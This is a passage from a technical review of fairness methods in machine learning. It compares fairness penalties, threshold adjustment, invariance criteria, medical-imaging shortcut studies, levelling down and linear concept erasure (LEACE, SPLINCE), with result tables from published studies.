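The December 2025 paper on the Cauchy–Schwarz regulariser allows a comparison of several penalties on both old and new census data. Its penalty uses the same three average similarities as MMD, but on a logarithmic scale:

log(average within group 1) + log(average within group 0) − 2·log(average across groups).

In the earlier example, where Z is ±1 in one group and 0 in the other, the averages are 0.51, 1 and 0.37, and the penalty is about 1.3. Multiplying all the similarities by the same number doesn't change the penalty, whereas MMD² would scale in proportion.

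The researchers trained each method on ten random splits and tuned it by cross-validation on the training data. The table shows results with sex as S. "Mean gap" is the absolute difference between the groups' average scores, which is proportional to the absolute value of the covariance. "Mutual information" is a penalty on how much the prediction reveals about S. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and some of the equal opportunity gaps are calculated from the published percentage changes.

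| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | New census income: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 82.0 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 81.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 80.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 | 81.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 80.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
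| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 81.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On Adult, the mean-gap penalty reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, nearly a third of the network's advantage over always answering "no". On the newer income task, it reduced accuracy by 0.7 points, and the network's advantage over a constant guess was much larger. With race as S on the newer task, the penalty cut the parity gap from 10.1 points to 0.6 without reducing accuracy. The original gap was smaller there, so the penalties had less to remove, but researchers who test mostly on Adult will probably overestimate the usual accuracy loss.

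On the Adult dataset, every penalty except Cauchy–Schwarz widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women as it closed the parity gap. This is expected, because a model that accepts women on weaker evidence to equalise selection rates also identifies a larger share of the women who are high earners.

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty appears to avoid this problem, but it cannot remove every disparity at once. If a model finds half of the high earners of each sex, selects men and women at the same rate, and wrongly selects 5% of low-earning men, it must wrongly select 15% of low-earning women. Neither fairness measure in the table covers this difference in false positive rates.

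The evidence for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty's advantage also comes from the team that designed it. On Adult, its fairness gap stayed low up to about 85% accuracy, while the gaps of the other methods rose abruptly at around 82%. The penalty was sensitive to its weight, however. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, but raising it again to 0.1 made the results less fair.

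Han and colleagues, who were not promoting a new method of their own, plotted all methods together, with each result divided by that of the unpenalised model on the same dataset. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, mainly on tabular data, and did relatively worse on images. For the penalties, a larger λ generally gave a smaller gap, so a designer can use λ to control the gap. The results for adversarial debiasing were scattered across the plot, and changing its weight did not move them predictably.

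They also found that training for long enough made the fairness figures stable by the end. They cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, tenfold at regular intervals and stopped once it fell below 0.00001.

### FairVIC

Barker and colleagues add three terms to the prediction loss. The first keeps each coordinate of the representation from shrinking to a constant. The second penalises the network if its prediction changes when someone flips the sensitive attribute in the input. The third, which they call covariance, is

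(1/N) · √( Σ_i ((ŷ_i − ȳ) · S_i)² ),

where ŷ_i is the score of person i, ȳ is the average score, N is the number of people, and S_i is 1 for the privileged group.

This formula is not a covariance, because it squares each deviation before adding, which stops deviations above and below the average from cancelling. If both groups had the same scores, the true covariance would be zero, but this term would still be positive unless everyone in the privileged group had the average score. It therefore also penalises the spread of scores within that group.

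The weights on the prediction loss and the three fairness terms add up to 1. In one experiment on Adult, with sex as S, Barker and colleagues varied the weight on the prediction loss and divided the rest equally among the fairness terms, which gives a trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Weight on prediction loss | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
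|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised network | 84.4% | 21.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 85.1% | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 84.8% | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 83.6% | 3.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 1.9 | 35.1 |

The parity gap fell by half with accuracy still slightly above the baseline. This is again partly because the baseline was weak, since the first fairness term alone raised accuracy to 84.8%. Below a weight of 0.3, the parity gap kept shrinking while the equalized odds gap grew to nearly three times its original size. In the last row, the network selected women slightly more often than men.

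With the weights chosen for Adult, accuracy was 82.8%, the parity gap was 0.9 points and the equalized odds gap was 29.9 points. Using only the covariance term and the prediction loss gave 81.1% accuracy, a parity gap of 2.8 points and an equalized odds gap of 35.4 points. The full method did better on COMPAS, with race as S, where it lost 1.2 points of accuracy but cut the parity gap from 29.4 points to 6.0 and the equalized odds gap from 32.8 to 9.8.

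The loss in accuracy was much larger on photographs. For predicting blond hair on CelebA, with sex as S, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 75.7%, while the parity gap fell from 46.7 points to 10.2. Barker and colleagues report an average loss of about 5%, which hides this range. They also chose the weights for each dataset after an ablation study on the tabular ones, so the reported results may be somewhat optimistic.

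### Predicting a number

Some models predict a number, such as a salary or a crime rate, rather than a yes-or-no decision. A common target for these models is *mean demographic parity*, which requires the average prediction to be the same at every value of S. Petrulionyte and colleagues measure departures from it with DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of S. When S is binary, DPVar equals the squared covariance between the prediction and S divided by Var(S), so it is a version of the covariance penalty.

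Covariance and DPVar differ for attributes such as age because covariance measures only a linear trend. To penalise DPVar directly, Petrulionyte and colleagues train a second network to predict the model's output from the demographic attribute S, and refit it as the model changes. The penalty then lowers predictions at values of S where the average prediction is above the overall mean, and raises them where it is below.

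They compared this with penalties from the covariance family. One was HSIC with linear kernels, which is the sum of the squared covariances between the prediction and each attribute. Combined with linear regression, it has an exact solution:

β = (XᵀX + ρI + (λ/n²)·XᵀHSSᵀHX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

β holds the regression weights, X the features, y the outcomes and S the sensitive attributes. X, y and S have one row per person. H subtracts each column's mean, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a small constant that discourages large weights. Gradient descent isn't needed. The other penalty was R², the share of variance in the predictions that a linear function of the attributes explains.

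The first experiment used artificial data in which the average outcome follows a wave as S changes, with the linear part of the wave removed. The covariance and R² penalties could not detect this pattern. One version of the direct method followed the best possible curve over almost its whole range.

The simple penalty, linear HSIC, did much better on real data. In the Communities and Crime data (1,994 records), S consisted of ten percentages describing race and ethnicity, age, foreign birth and limited English, and the models predicted violent crime from 72 other features. Linear HSIC matched both versions of the direct method over most of the range, and these three had the best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. The entire search over settings took 0.58 seconds for linear HSIC, compared with 9.4 and 46.6 seconds for the direct methods. The R² penalty reached the smallest disparity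 but lost much more accuracy.

The researchers ran a wider test on 21 public datasets, choosing several features to serve as S. They set three limits on DPVar and counted how often each method had the lowest prediction error within each limit. One version of the direct method won most often at all three limits, with its largest lead at the strictest, even though both versions learned to predict the outcome from only half of the labels that the other methods used.

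### Penalties on text representations

*Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) penalised the representation itself, whereas the experiments described so far penalised a score. It used Twitter messages like those in Elazar and Goldberg's study. One task was again to predict a message's sentiment while hiding its author's race, with balanced labels.

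They compared an adversary with several measures of the distance between the two groups' representations. One of these, the Wasserstein distance, is the cost of moving one group's distribution onto the other's. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, its square is

Σ_j [(μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)² + (σ₁ⱼ − σ₀ⱼ)²],

where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation in coordinate j. With groups of equal size, the first part is 16 times the covariance penalty, and the second part adds a penalty on differences in spread. The Sinkhorn divergence approximates the same cost without assuming normal distributions.

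The table shows results for a small recurrent network trained from scratch and for BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text. The probe predicts race from the frozen representation.

| Method | Small network: task accuracy | Small network: probe | BERT: task accuracy | BERT: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.2% | 68.7% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Adversary | 71.9% | 56.1% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
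| MMD | 70.3% | 55.7% | 71.0% | 56.2% |
| Wasserstein, normal distributions | 69.3% | 50.0% | 72.3% | 54.2% |
| Sinkhorn | 70.4% | 56.5% | 73.8% | 54.3% |

The small network lost 3.9 points of task accuracy when the Wasserstein penalty reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. BERT's representation initially contained more information about race, and the adversary removed little of it. The Sinkhorn penalty removed most of it and lowered task accuracy by 2.4 points. Each row shows one result at a single value of λ, and these values differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods at equal protection.

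With BERT, λ was also hard to set. Results jumped from almost no protection to a representation that had lost the information needed for the task, with little in between. The values of most of the statistical penalties predicted well how a probe would do later, with a correlation of at least 0.78, while the adversary's loss was a poor predictor. Each pass through the data took only about 5% less time with the statistical penalties than with the adversary, so the main practical benefit of the penalties was simpler training.

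### Adjusting thresholds after training

A designer can also leave training unchanged and then set a separate decision threshold for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared this approach with fairness methods on a large scale, and the thresholds matched or beat all of them.

They used equalized odds as the criterion. For each group, each threshold on the model's score gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Their method searches for the combination of thresholds that makes the fewest errors while no two groups differ by more than a chosen amount r in either rate. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Requiring exactly equal rates can force the classifier to make some decisions at random, but allowing a small difference often avoids this.

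Cruz and Hardt argue that thresholds have looked worse than they are, partly because researchers usually required exact equality from thresholds but allowed other methods some remaining gap. Zafar and colleagues' police-stop experiment has this problem because the covariance constraint was slightly more accurate than separate thresholds but left a larger gap in false positive rates.

The other mistake is using a weak baseline. To correct it, Cruz and Hardt reversed the effect of each fairness method, which they call *unprocessing*. They took the scores of a finished fair model and chose the most accurate threshold for each group, without any fairness limit. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are, whatever method produced them.

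On each dataset, the researchers trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all the models, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and adjusted only that model's thresholds for each value of r. Across 11 test scenarios and 11,000 models, its curve on new data was above or level with every other model's, within the margin of error. Most datasets were split into four racial groups, and the most accurate model for the census income task had an error-rate gap of 38 points between some groups. With only White and Black people, the gap was 16 points.

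The competing methods included a *correlation remover*, which preprocesses the data by subtracting from each feature the part that a linear function of S predicts. Its trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were poor on every dataset. But on two of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was a tree ensemble trained on features from the correlation remover. The ensemble's scores were accurate, and the thresholds could then make its decisions fair. Cruz and Hardt did not test a covariance penalty in the training loss.

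The theory behind the result comes from Hardt and colleagues, who proved that if an unconstrained model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to satisfy equalized odds. Tree ensembles may produce such scores on tabular data. The study did not cover images or text, where an unconstrained model's scores may be further from the best possible predictions.

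Separate thresholds for each group are not always an option. They require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and Google's systems did not have that information. United States law forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests. An attribute such as a ten-part demographic profile has no groups to assign thresholds to, since nearly every community has its own value. Thresholds also change only the decisions, so they leave demographic information in a representation that its owner wants to release.

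In those cases, the threshold curve is still worth plotting if the test data include group labels. It shows how accurate the decisions could be if the designer could use S, and therefore how much of a penalty's accuracy loss comes from being unable to use it.

### The results side by side

The gaps in the table are in percentage points and cannot be compared between rows that use different measures. For the text experiments, the gain is the drop in accuracy of a probe that predicts race.

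| Study | Dataset and attribute | Penalty | Fairness gain | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost and colleagues | Adult, sex | Correlation | False positive gap 14 → 2 | 20 |
| Prost and colleagues | Adult, sex | MMD | False positive gap 14 → below 1 | about 2 |
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | Adult, sex | Mean gap | Parity gap 16.5 → 1.3 | 3.2 |
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | Adult, sex | Cauchy–Schwarz | Parity gap 16.5 → 2.4 | 2.3 |
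| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | New census income, sex | Mean gap | Parity gap 10.3 → 1.0 | 0.7 |
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | New census income, race | Mean gap | Parity gap 10.1 → 0.6 | 0 |
| Barker and colleagues | Adult, sex | FairVIC | Parity gap 21.7 → 0.9, but equalized odds gap 13.3 → 29.9 | 1.6 |
| Barker and colleagues | COMPAS, race | FairVIC | Parity gap 29.4 → 6.0 | 1.2 |
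| Barker and colleagues | CelebA, sex | FairVIC | Parity gap 46.7 → 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Colombo and colleagues | Twitter, race, small network | Wasserstein | Probe 68.7% → 50.0% | 3.9 |
| Colombo and colleagues | Twitter, race, BERT | Sinkhorn | Probe 76.7% → 54.3% | 2.4 |

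## Does removing demographic information make decisions fairer?

Removing demographic information can make decisions fairer or less fair, depending on the dataset and the fairness criterion. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both. On Dutch census records, hiding sex in the representation almost equalised the rates at which men and women received positive predictions, but widened the gap in their error rates from 5 points to 31. In chest X-ray models, hiding sex as far as the method could halved the gap in error rates and lowered the AUROC by only 0.01.

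### Demographic shortcuts in medical imaging

The main argument for removal is that a model may use group membership as a *shortcut*, a pattern that helps prediction on average but has no bearing on the individual case. If most patients with an enlarged heart in the training data are old, a network can give a higher disease score to any X-ray that looks like an old person's, and it will tend to miss the disease in young patients.

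*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that this happens. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, either to detect one of three conditions or to predict that the patient had none. They used a probe to predict age, race or sex from each network's last layer, and measured how much the network's rate of missed disease differed between groups.

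Networks whose last layer contained more information about a patient's age, race or sex also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that predicted "no finding", 0.71 for race in networks that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detected a collapsed lung. For enlarged hearts, the rates of missed disease among patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 differed by 20 percentage points without correction. Adversarial debiasing, which removes demographic information, closed this gap at a similar AUROC.

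The advantage carried over to other hospitals when Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five more collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The network that revealed least about demographics had a smaller fairness gap at these sites, on average, than the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods they compared, adversarial debiasing gave the smallest average gap at the new sites.

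Networks that predicted "no finding" with smaller error gaps between groups had lower average precision, and the accuracy of their probabilities differed more from group to group. The probe was a logistic regression, so a low score does not rule out nonlinear traces of age or race.

A correlation across networks does not prove that the encoding causes the gap. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) tested this by changing the encoding directly. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues gave a network a second output that predicts age, and multiplied its gradient by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it do so less, as in gradient reversal. They trained 125 networks on each version of the data and checked whether unfairness rose with how strongly the networks encoded age.

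For detecting fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between how well networks encoded age and how unfair they were was only 0.22 on the original data. It rose to 0.67 when patients were dropped so that those with and without fluid differed in average age by 11 years. When the ages were balanced, the correlation was not significant. Networks that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in fairness. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the skewed data.

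Brown and colleagues found that networks trained to detect enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, and some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate. A model that recognised acne in skin photographs also encoded age strongly and performed unequally across age groups. But changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change how unfair it was, so removing age information would have been the wrong way to make it fairer.

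Two other studies of medical images are consistent with the shortcut explanation but do not separate it from other explanations. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large chest X-ray model encoded far more information about race than radiologists could recognise, and that its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images made demographics harder to detect and improved fairness, without a penalty term.

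### Can later users still misuse the representation?

The second argument for removal is that a data owner can release Z safely, because nobody can misuse information that Z does not contain. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that removal doesn't protect against every later misuse. A representation that distinguishes people at all can't guarantee demographic parity on every task if the population can change, and it can't guarantee equalized odds on every task even if the population stays the same.

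For example, suppose Z sorts people into two categories, A and B, each containing half of the men and half of the women. A lender who accepts everyone in A accepts both sexes equally often. But if only the men in A and the women in B would repay, the lender accepts every man who would repay and no woman who would. In a city where most men fall into A and most women into B, the lender would also accept men more often than women.

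Z may also still contain demographic information. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that searched many types of model for the one that best predicted S from Z. Four of the methods, including adversarial debiasing and the original prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, compute Z without randomness or rounding. For these four, the search still found models that predicted S well above chance at many or all penalty weights. For methods that add random noise or round Z to a few values, predictions of S were close to chance at high weights.

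Cerrato and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed rule can move people's representations closer together but usually still gives different people different ones. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the representation Z contains exactly as much information about the demographic attribute S as the input did, though it may be harder to extract. This theorem does not cover layers that turn negative numbers into zero, but in their tests an adversarially trained network with such layers also leaked information about S. They did not test a correlation penalty, but an ordinary network trained with one also computes Z by a fixed rule, so the same concern applies.

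Removing demographic information doesn't protect every kind of privacy either. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, studied attacks that work out whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. They trained sets of 200 small classifiers on the frozen outputs of chest X-ray models. A patient's exposure to these attacks had practically no relation to how clearly the outputs revealed their sex, race or age. Erasing the linear traces of all three attributes did not reduce exposure, but it narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often disease was missed.

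### Two kinds of invariance

Marginal invariance, where the representation Z has the same distribution in every group, implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires Z to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same true label, and it implies equalized odds.

Because of the limit that Roh and colleagues proved, a useful model cannot be both marginally and class-conditionally invariant when base rates differ. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 are truly positive. The table compares a class-conditionally invariant classifier that finds 80% of the positives in each group with a marginally invariant one that selects 40% of each group and makes only the mistakes this requires.

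| Invariance | Group | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of those selected who are truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 1 | 52% | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Class-conditional | 0 | 24% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Marginal | 1 | 40% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Marginal | 0 | 40% | 100% | 25% | 50% |

The last column shows that both kinds also conflict with *calibration by group*, which requires a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being positive in every group. Under marginal invariance, both groups have the same average score, but their true rates are 60% and 20%, so the average must be wrong for at least one of them. Under class-conditional invariance, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person in group a with representation z is positive:

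odds = b_a / (1 − b_a) · p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0),

where b_a is the group's base rate. The second fraction is the same for both groups, but the first is 1.5 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 0. A person in group 1 with a 50% chance of being positive therefore has the same Z as a person in group 0 with a 14% chance, and a model that sees only Z must give them the same score. Equal error rates at one particular threshold are a weaker requirement, and calibrated scores can sometimes meet it.

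Class-conditional invariance can also hide real differences among people with the same label. If the women with a disease are usually sicker than the men with it, the method has to represent mild cases in men and severe cases in women the same way.

### What happened on seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks from CheXpert, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart. S was race for COMPAS, the share of Black residents for Communities and Crime, and sex for the rest. Their method, a *fair normalizing flow*, explicitly estimates each group's probability distribution and trains the model to bring the distributions closer together. They trained 1,800 models on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays, using several base rates and penalty weights.

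The table gives results on data with half of the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate, which made the base rates more unequal. In the Dutch data, where a positive label is a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. Each cell lists the unpenalised model, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. Gaps are in percentage points.

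| Dataset | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| X-ray: edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
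| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the parity gap on all seven tasks but widened the equalized odds gap on four of them. On the Dutch data, its scores overestimated women's chance of a high-level occupation by 22 points on average and underestimated men's by about as much. The resulting 44-point difference in bias between the sexes was twice that of the unpenalised model.

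On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, marginal invariance narrowed the equalized odds gap. On edema, the gap fell from 10 points to 2 at a medium penalty weight, then rose to 5 at the highest. The unpenalised model probably favoured one sex even among patients with the same diagnosis, so a moderate penalty corrected the gap and a stronger one overcorrected it. At the medium weight, marginal invariance did about as well on equalized odds as the strongest class-conditional setting, with the same AUROC. The same happened on the enlarged-heart task.

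An inconsistency in the class-conditional results weakens the comparison on the tabular data. An appendix lists them for each of the three training seeds, and they are much worse than the averages in the table above. The equalized odds gap is 41 to 48 points on Adult, instead of 8, and 6 or 7 on the Dutch data, instead of 3. The marginal invariance results agree in both places, so the evidence that marginal invariance does harm is stronger than the evidence that class-conditional invariance avoids that harm.

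The effect on fairness also depends on the decision threshold, which Parikh and colleagues chose on validation data. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance cut the equalized odds gap on Adult from 39 points to 6, because the model then predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. On the Dutch data, marginal invariance widened the gap with both the fixed threshold and the thresholds chosen on validation data.

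One of their tests closely matches the label-conditional covariance penalty. They retrained the last layer of the unpenalised Dutch model with a penalty of λ times the squared gap in mean scores between men and women, summed over the two true labels. At λ = 100 the mean gaps were zero to three decimal places, but the equalized odds gap rose from 5.5 points to 8.1, and the AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.883. The two groups' score distributions still differed in other ways.

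### Methods that did not hide the attribute

Many published fairness improvements may not come from removing demographic information. Parikh and colleagues used adversarial debiasing on the X-rays at eight strengths and with five training seeds, and a probe could still predict the patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Fairness gaps sometimes shrank anyway, partly because the diagnoses got worse.

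Parikh and colleagues also tried 51 configurations of other methods and controls on edema, with one seed each. A configuration failed if a linear or nonlinear probe could predict sex better than chance. Six methods failed in every configuration, including the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and the normalizing flow itself. The MMD and HSIC penalties each passed in one of five configurations, where Z had only two coordinates, but with a lower diagnostic AUROC. Several methods passed with linear probes but failed with nonlinear ones. Parikh and colleagues warn that these results are exploratory and do not show that any method fails in general.

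Yang and colleagues used adversarial debiasing and a linear probe, but the probe may have missed demographic information in their fairer networks. If so, the improvement in fairness would still be real, but it would not show that complete removal is the right goal. Parikh and colleagues conclude that models should encode no more demographic information than accurate prediction requires. All of their unpenalised models encoded more than that.

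### When base rates change after training

A disease can become more common in one group because of a new drug or new diagnostic criteria. Class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change if the model's inputs for people with each label have the same distribution as before, but marginal invariance does not.

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and both base rates are 30%. It then selects 31% of each group. If one group's base rate rises to 50% and the error rates stay the same, the classifier selects 45% of that group, because it finds 80% of a larger number of positives.

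Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates across groups, then tested them on data with increasingly different base rates. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 2 points to 19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed at 3 to 5 points, while the parity gap grew from 1 point to 32, as the theory predicts.

### When accuracy for every group is the goal

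Doctors usually want the best possible diagnosis for each group, even if some difference remains. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removal cannot achieve this when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They divide the input into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership, such as skin pigmentation in a photograph of a lesion. The argument has three steps:

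1. If the group features add nothing to the prediction of Y, ordinary training ignores them, and there is nothing to remove. Removal can therefore have an effect only if the group features help to predict Y in the training data.
2. Discarding those features is harmless only if they do not help to predict Y in the test data.
3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the features cannot help in one and not in the other. Removal therefore either has no effect or loses useful information.

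The first step assumes unlimited data and ideal training. The X-ray results above show that real networks encode sex even when it helps little, so when data is limited, removing it may still make a model less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on skin, eye and chest images. When the training and test data matched, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They then corrupted one group's training data by dropping examples, altering images or changing labels, and tested on unaltered data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when they had altered the images and the attribute was already easy to predict from them. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal lowered accuracy substantially for both groups, probably because the features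 that reveal the group also help to diagnose the disease.

Designers can rarely check in advance which of these cases applies, because the check requires unbiased test data, and a designer who had such data could train on it instead.

### Levelling down

The results of Yang and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues are compatible, because a gap between groups can close without any group doing better. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use *levelling down* to mean making the better-off group worse off only to match the other. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk" finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. When further changes would cause too many false alarms and a gap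 remains, the designer can still close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More cancers among white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

Fairness methods tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires the rates to match but does not set their level. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset with three different criteria. Each time, the method raised the relevant rate for one sex and lowered it for the other.

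The objection to levelling down is strongest where a correct decision for one person does not disadvantage anyone else, as in diagnosis. But if an employer has a fixed number of jobs, lowering one group's selection rate makes room for applicants from the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justified in practice, and that developers do not collect the evidence that could justify it.

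They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. A hospital could require a model to find at least 85% of cancers in every group, then choose the most accurate model that does so. This usually lowers overall accuracy more than levelling down does, because the designer has to change predictions that the model is more confident about. Levelling down is easy to detect if researchers report the rate for each group, but they usually report only the gap between groups.

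## Can demographic information be removed from the embeddings of a finished model?

Applying a single formula to finished embeddings can prevent any linear probe from predicting sex or race better than a constant guess. Nonlinear probes often still recover both almost as well as before, and the methods that prevent this reduce accuracy more.

*Embeddings* are the representations that a large pretrained model outputs for others to reuse. A hospital might run its X-rays through such a model once and then train a dozen small classifiers on the results. The hospital did not train the model and can rarely afford to retrain it, so it usually cannot add a correlation penalty to the training. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a face recognition network also changes every stored embedding, so everyone in the database would have to enrol again. *Concept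 erasure* edits the embeddings and leaves the model unchanged.

### The LEACE edit

Linear guardedness requires zero covariance between S and every coordinate of the embedding. *LEACE* derives the smallest edit that achieves this. It needs one sample of embeddings with known S, and has three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of Z. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
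2. Find the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with S. If S has two values there is only one, the line through the two group means. Keep only the part of each embedding that lies along it.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and subtract the result from the original embedding.

For two groups, the steps combine into

r(z) = z − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where v is the list of covariances between S and each coordinate. Up to a constant, the term in square brackets is the best linear adversary's guess about S from the earlier section. The edit moves each person parallel to the line between the group means until the adversary's guess is the same for everyone.

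In the earlier example, Z₂ is noise with a variance of 4, Z₁ is S plus the same noise, and the groups are the same size. Here v is (0.25, 0), and the adversary's guess depends on Z₁ − Z₂. The formula leaves Z₂ unchanged and replaces Z₁ with Z₂ + 0.5. If two people both have a noise value of 3, the one in group 1 starts at (4, 3), the one in group 0 starts at (3, 3), and the formula moves both to (3.5, 3).

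Each person's embedding moves by 0.5, a mean squared change of 0.25. *Mean projection* skips the whitening and removes all variation along the line between the original group means. In the example, this sets Z₁ to its average for everyone, a mean squared change of 4.25, or 17 times as much. With two groups, *spectral attribute removal* is the same edit as mean projection. With more groups, it removes the main directions of the covariance matrix between Z and S. *Fair PCA* searches for the best lower-dimensional approximation that hides S.

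With suitable settings, all of these methods bring the covariance to zero, but LEACE changes the embeddings least on average. No other *affine* edit, meaning one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, reaches zero covariance with a smaller average change. This is also true for other measures of distance, such as those that weight some coordinates more than others, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which coordinates matter.

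Language model researchers often use a similar edit called *steering*, which adds or subtracts the difference between two group means inside the model. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that removing a representation's component along this difference is equivalent to LEACE if the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The example above violates that condition, which is why mean projection changes the representations so much more than LEACE does. Subtracting twice the component reverses the covariance between representation and group instead of removing it, and Gaintseva and colleagues use this to replace one concept with another.

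### Keeping the covariance with the task label

LEACE does not take the task into account, so it may remove information about Y that lies in the same direction as S. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which also requires the covariance between Z and Y to stay exactly the same.

For two groups, both edits have the form

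r(z) = z − v · [aᵀ(z − μ)].

LEACE and SPLINCE both move people's embeddings along the same direction, and the weights a determine how far each person's embedding moves. The edited embeddings have zero covariance with S if aᵀv = 1, where v is the list of covariances between S and each coordinate. LEACE chooses the weights that meet this condition with the least movement. SPLINCE also requires aᵀu = 0, where u is the list of covariances between Y and each coordinate, so the edit cannot change the covariance with Y.

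The price is a larger edit, and it depends on the angle between v and u after whitening:

| Angle between v and u | Covariance with Y that LEACE keeps | Mean squared change, SPLINCE relative to LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1 |
| 60° | 87% | 1.3 |
| 30° | 50% | 4 |
| 10° | 17% | 33 |

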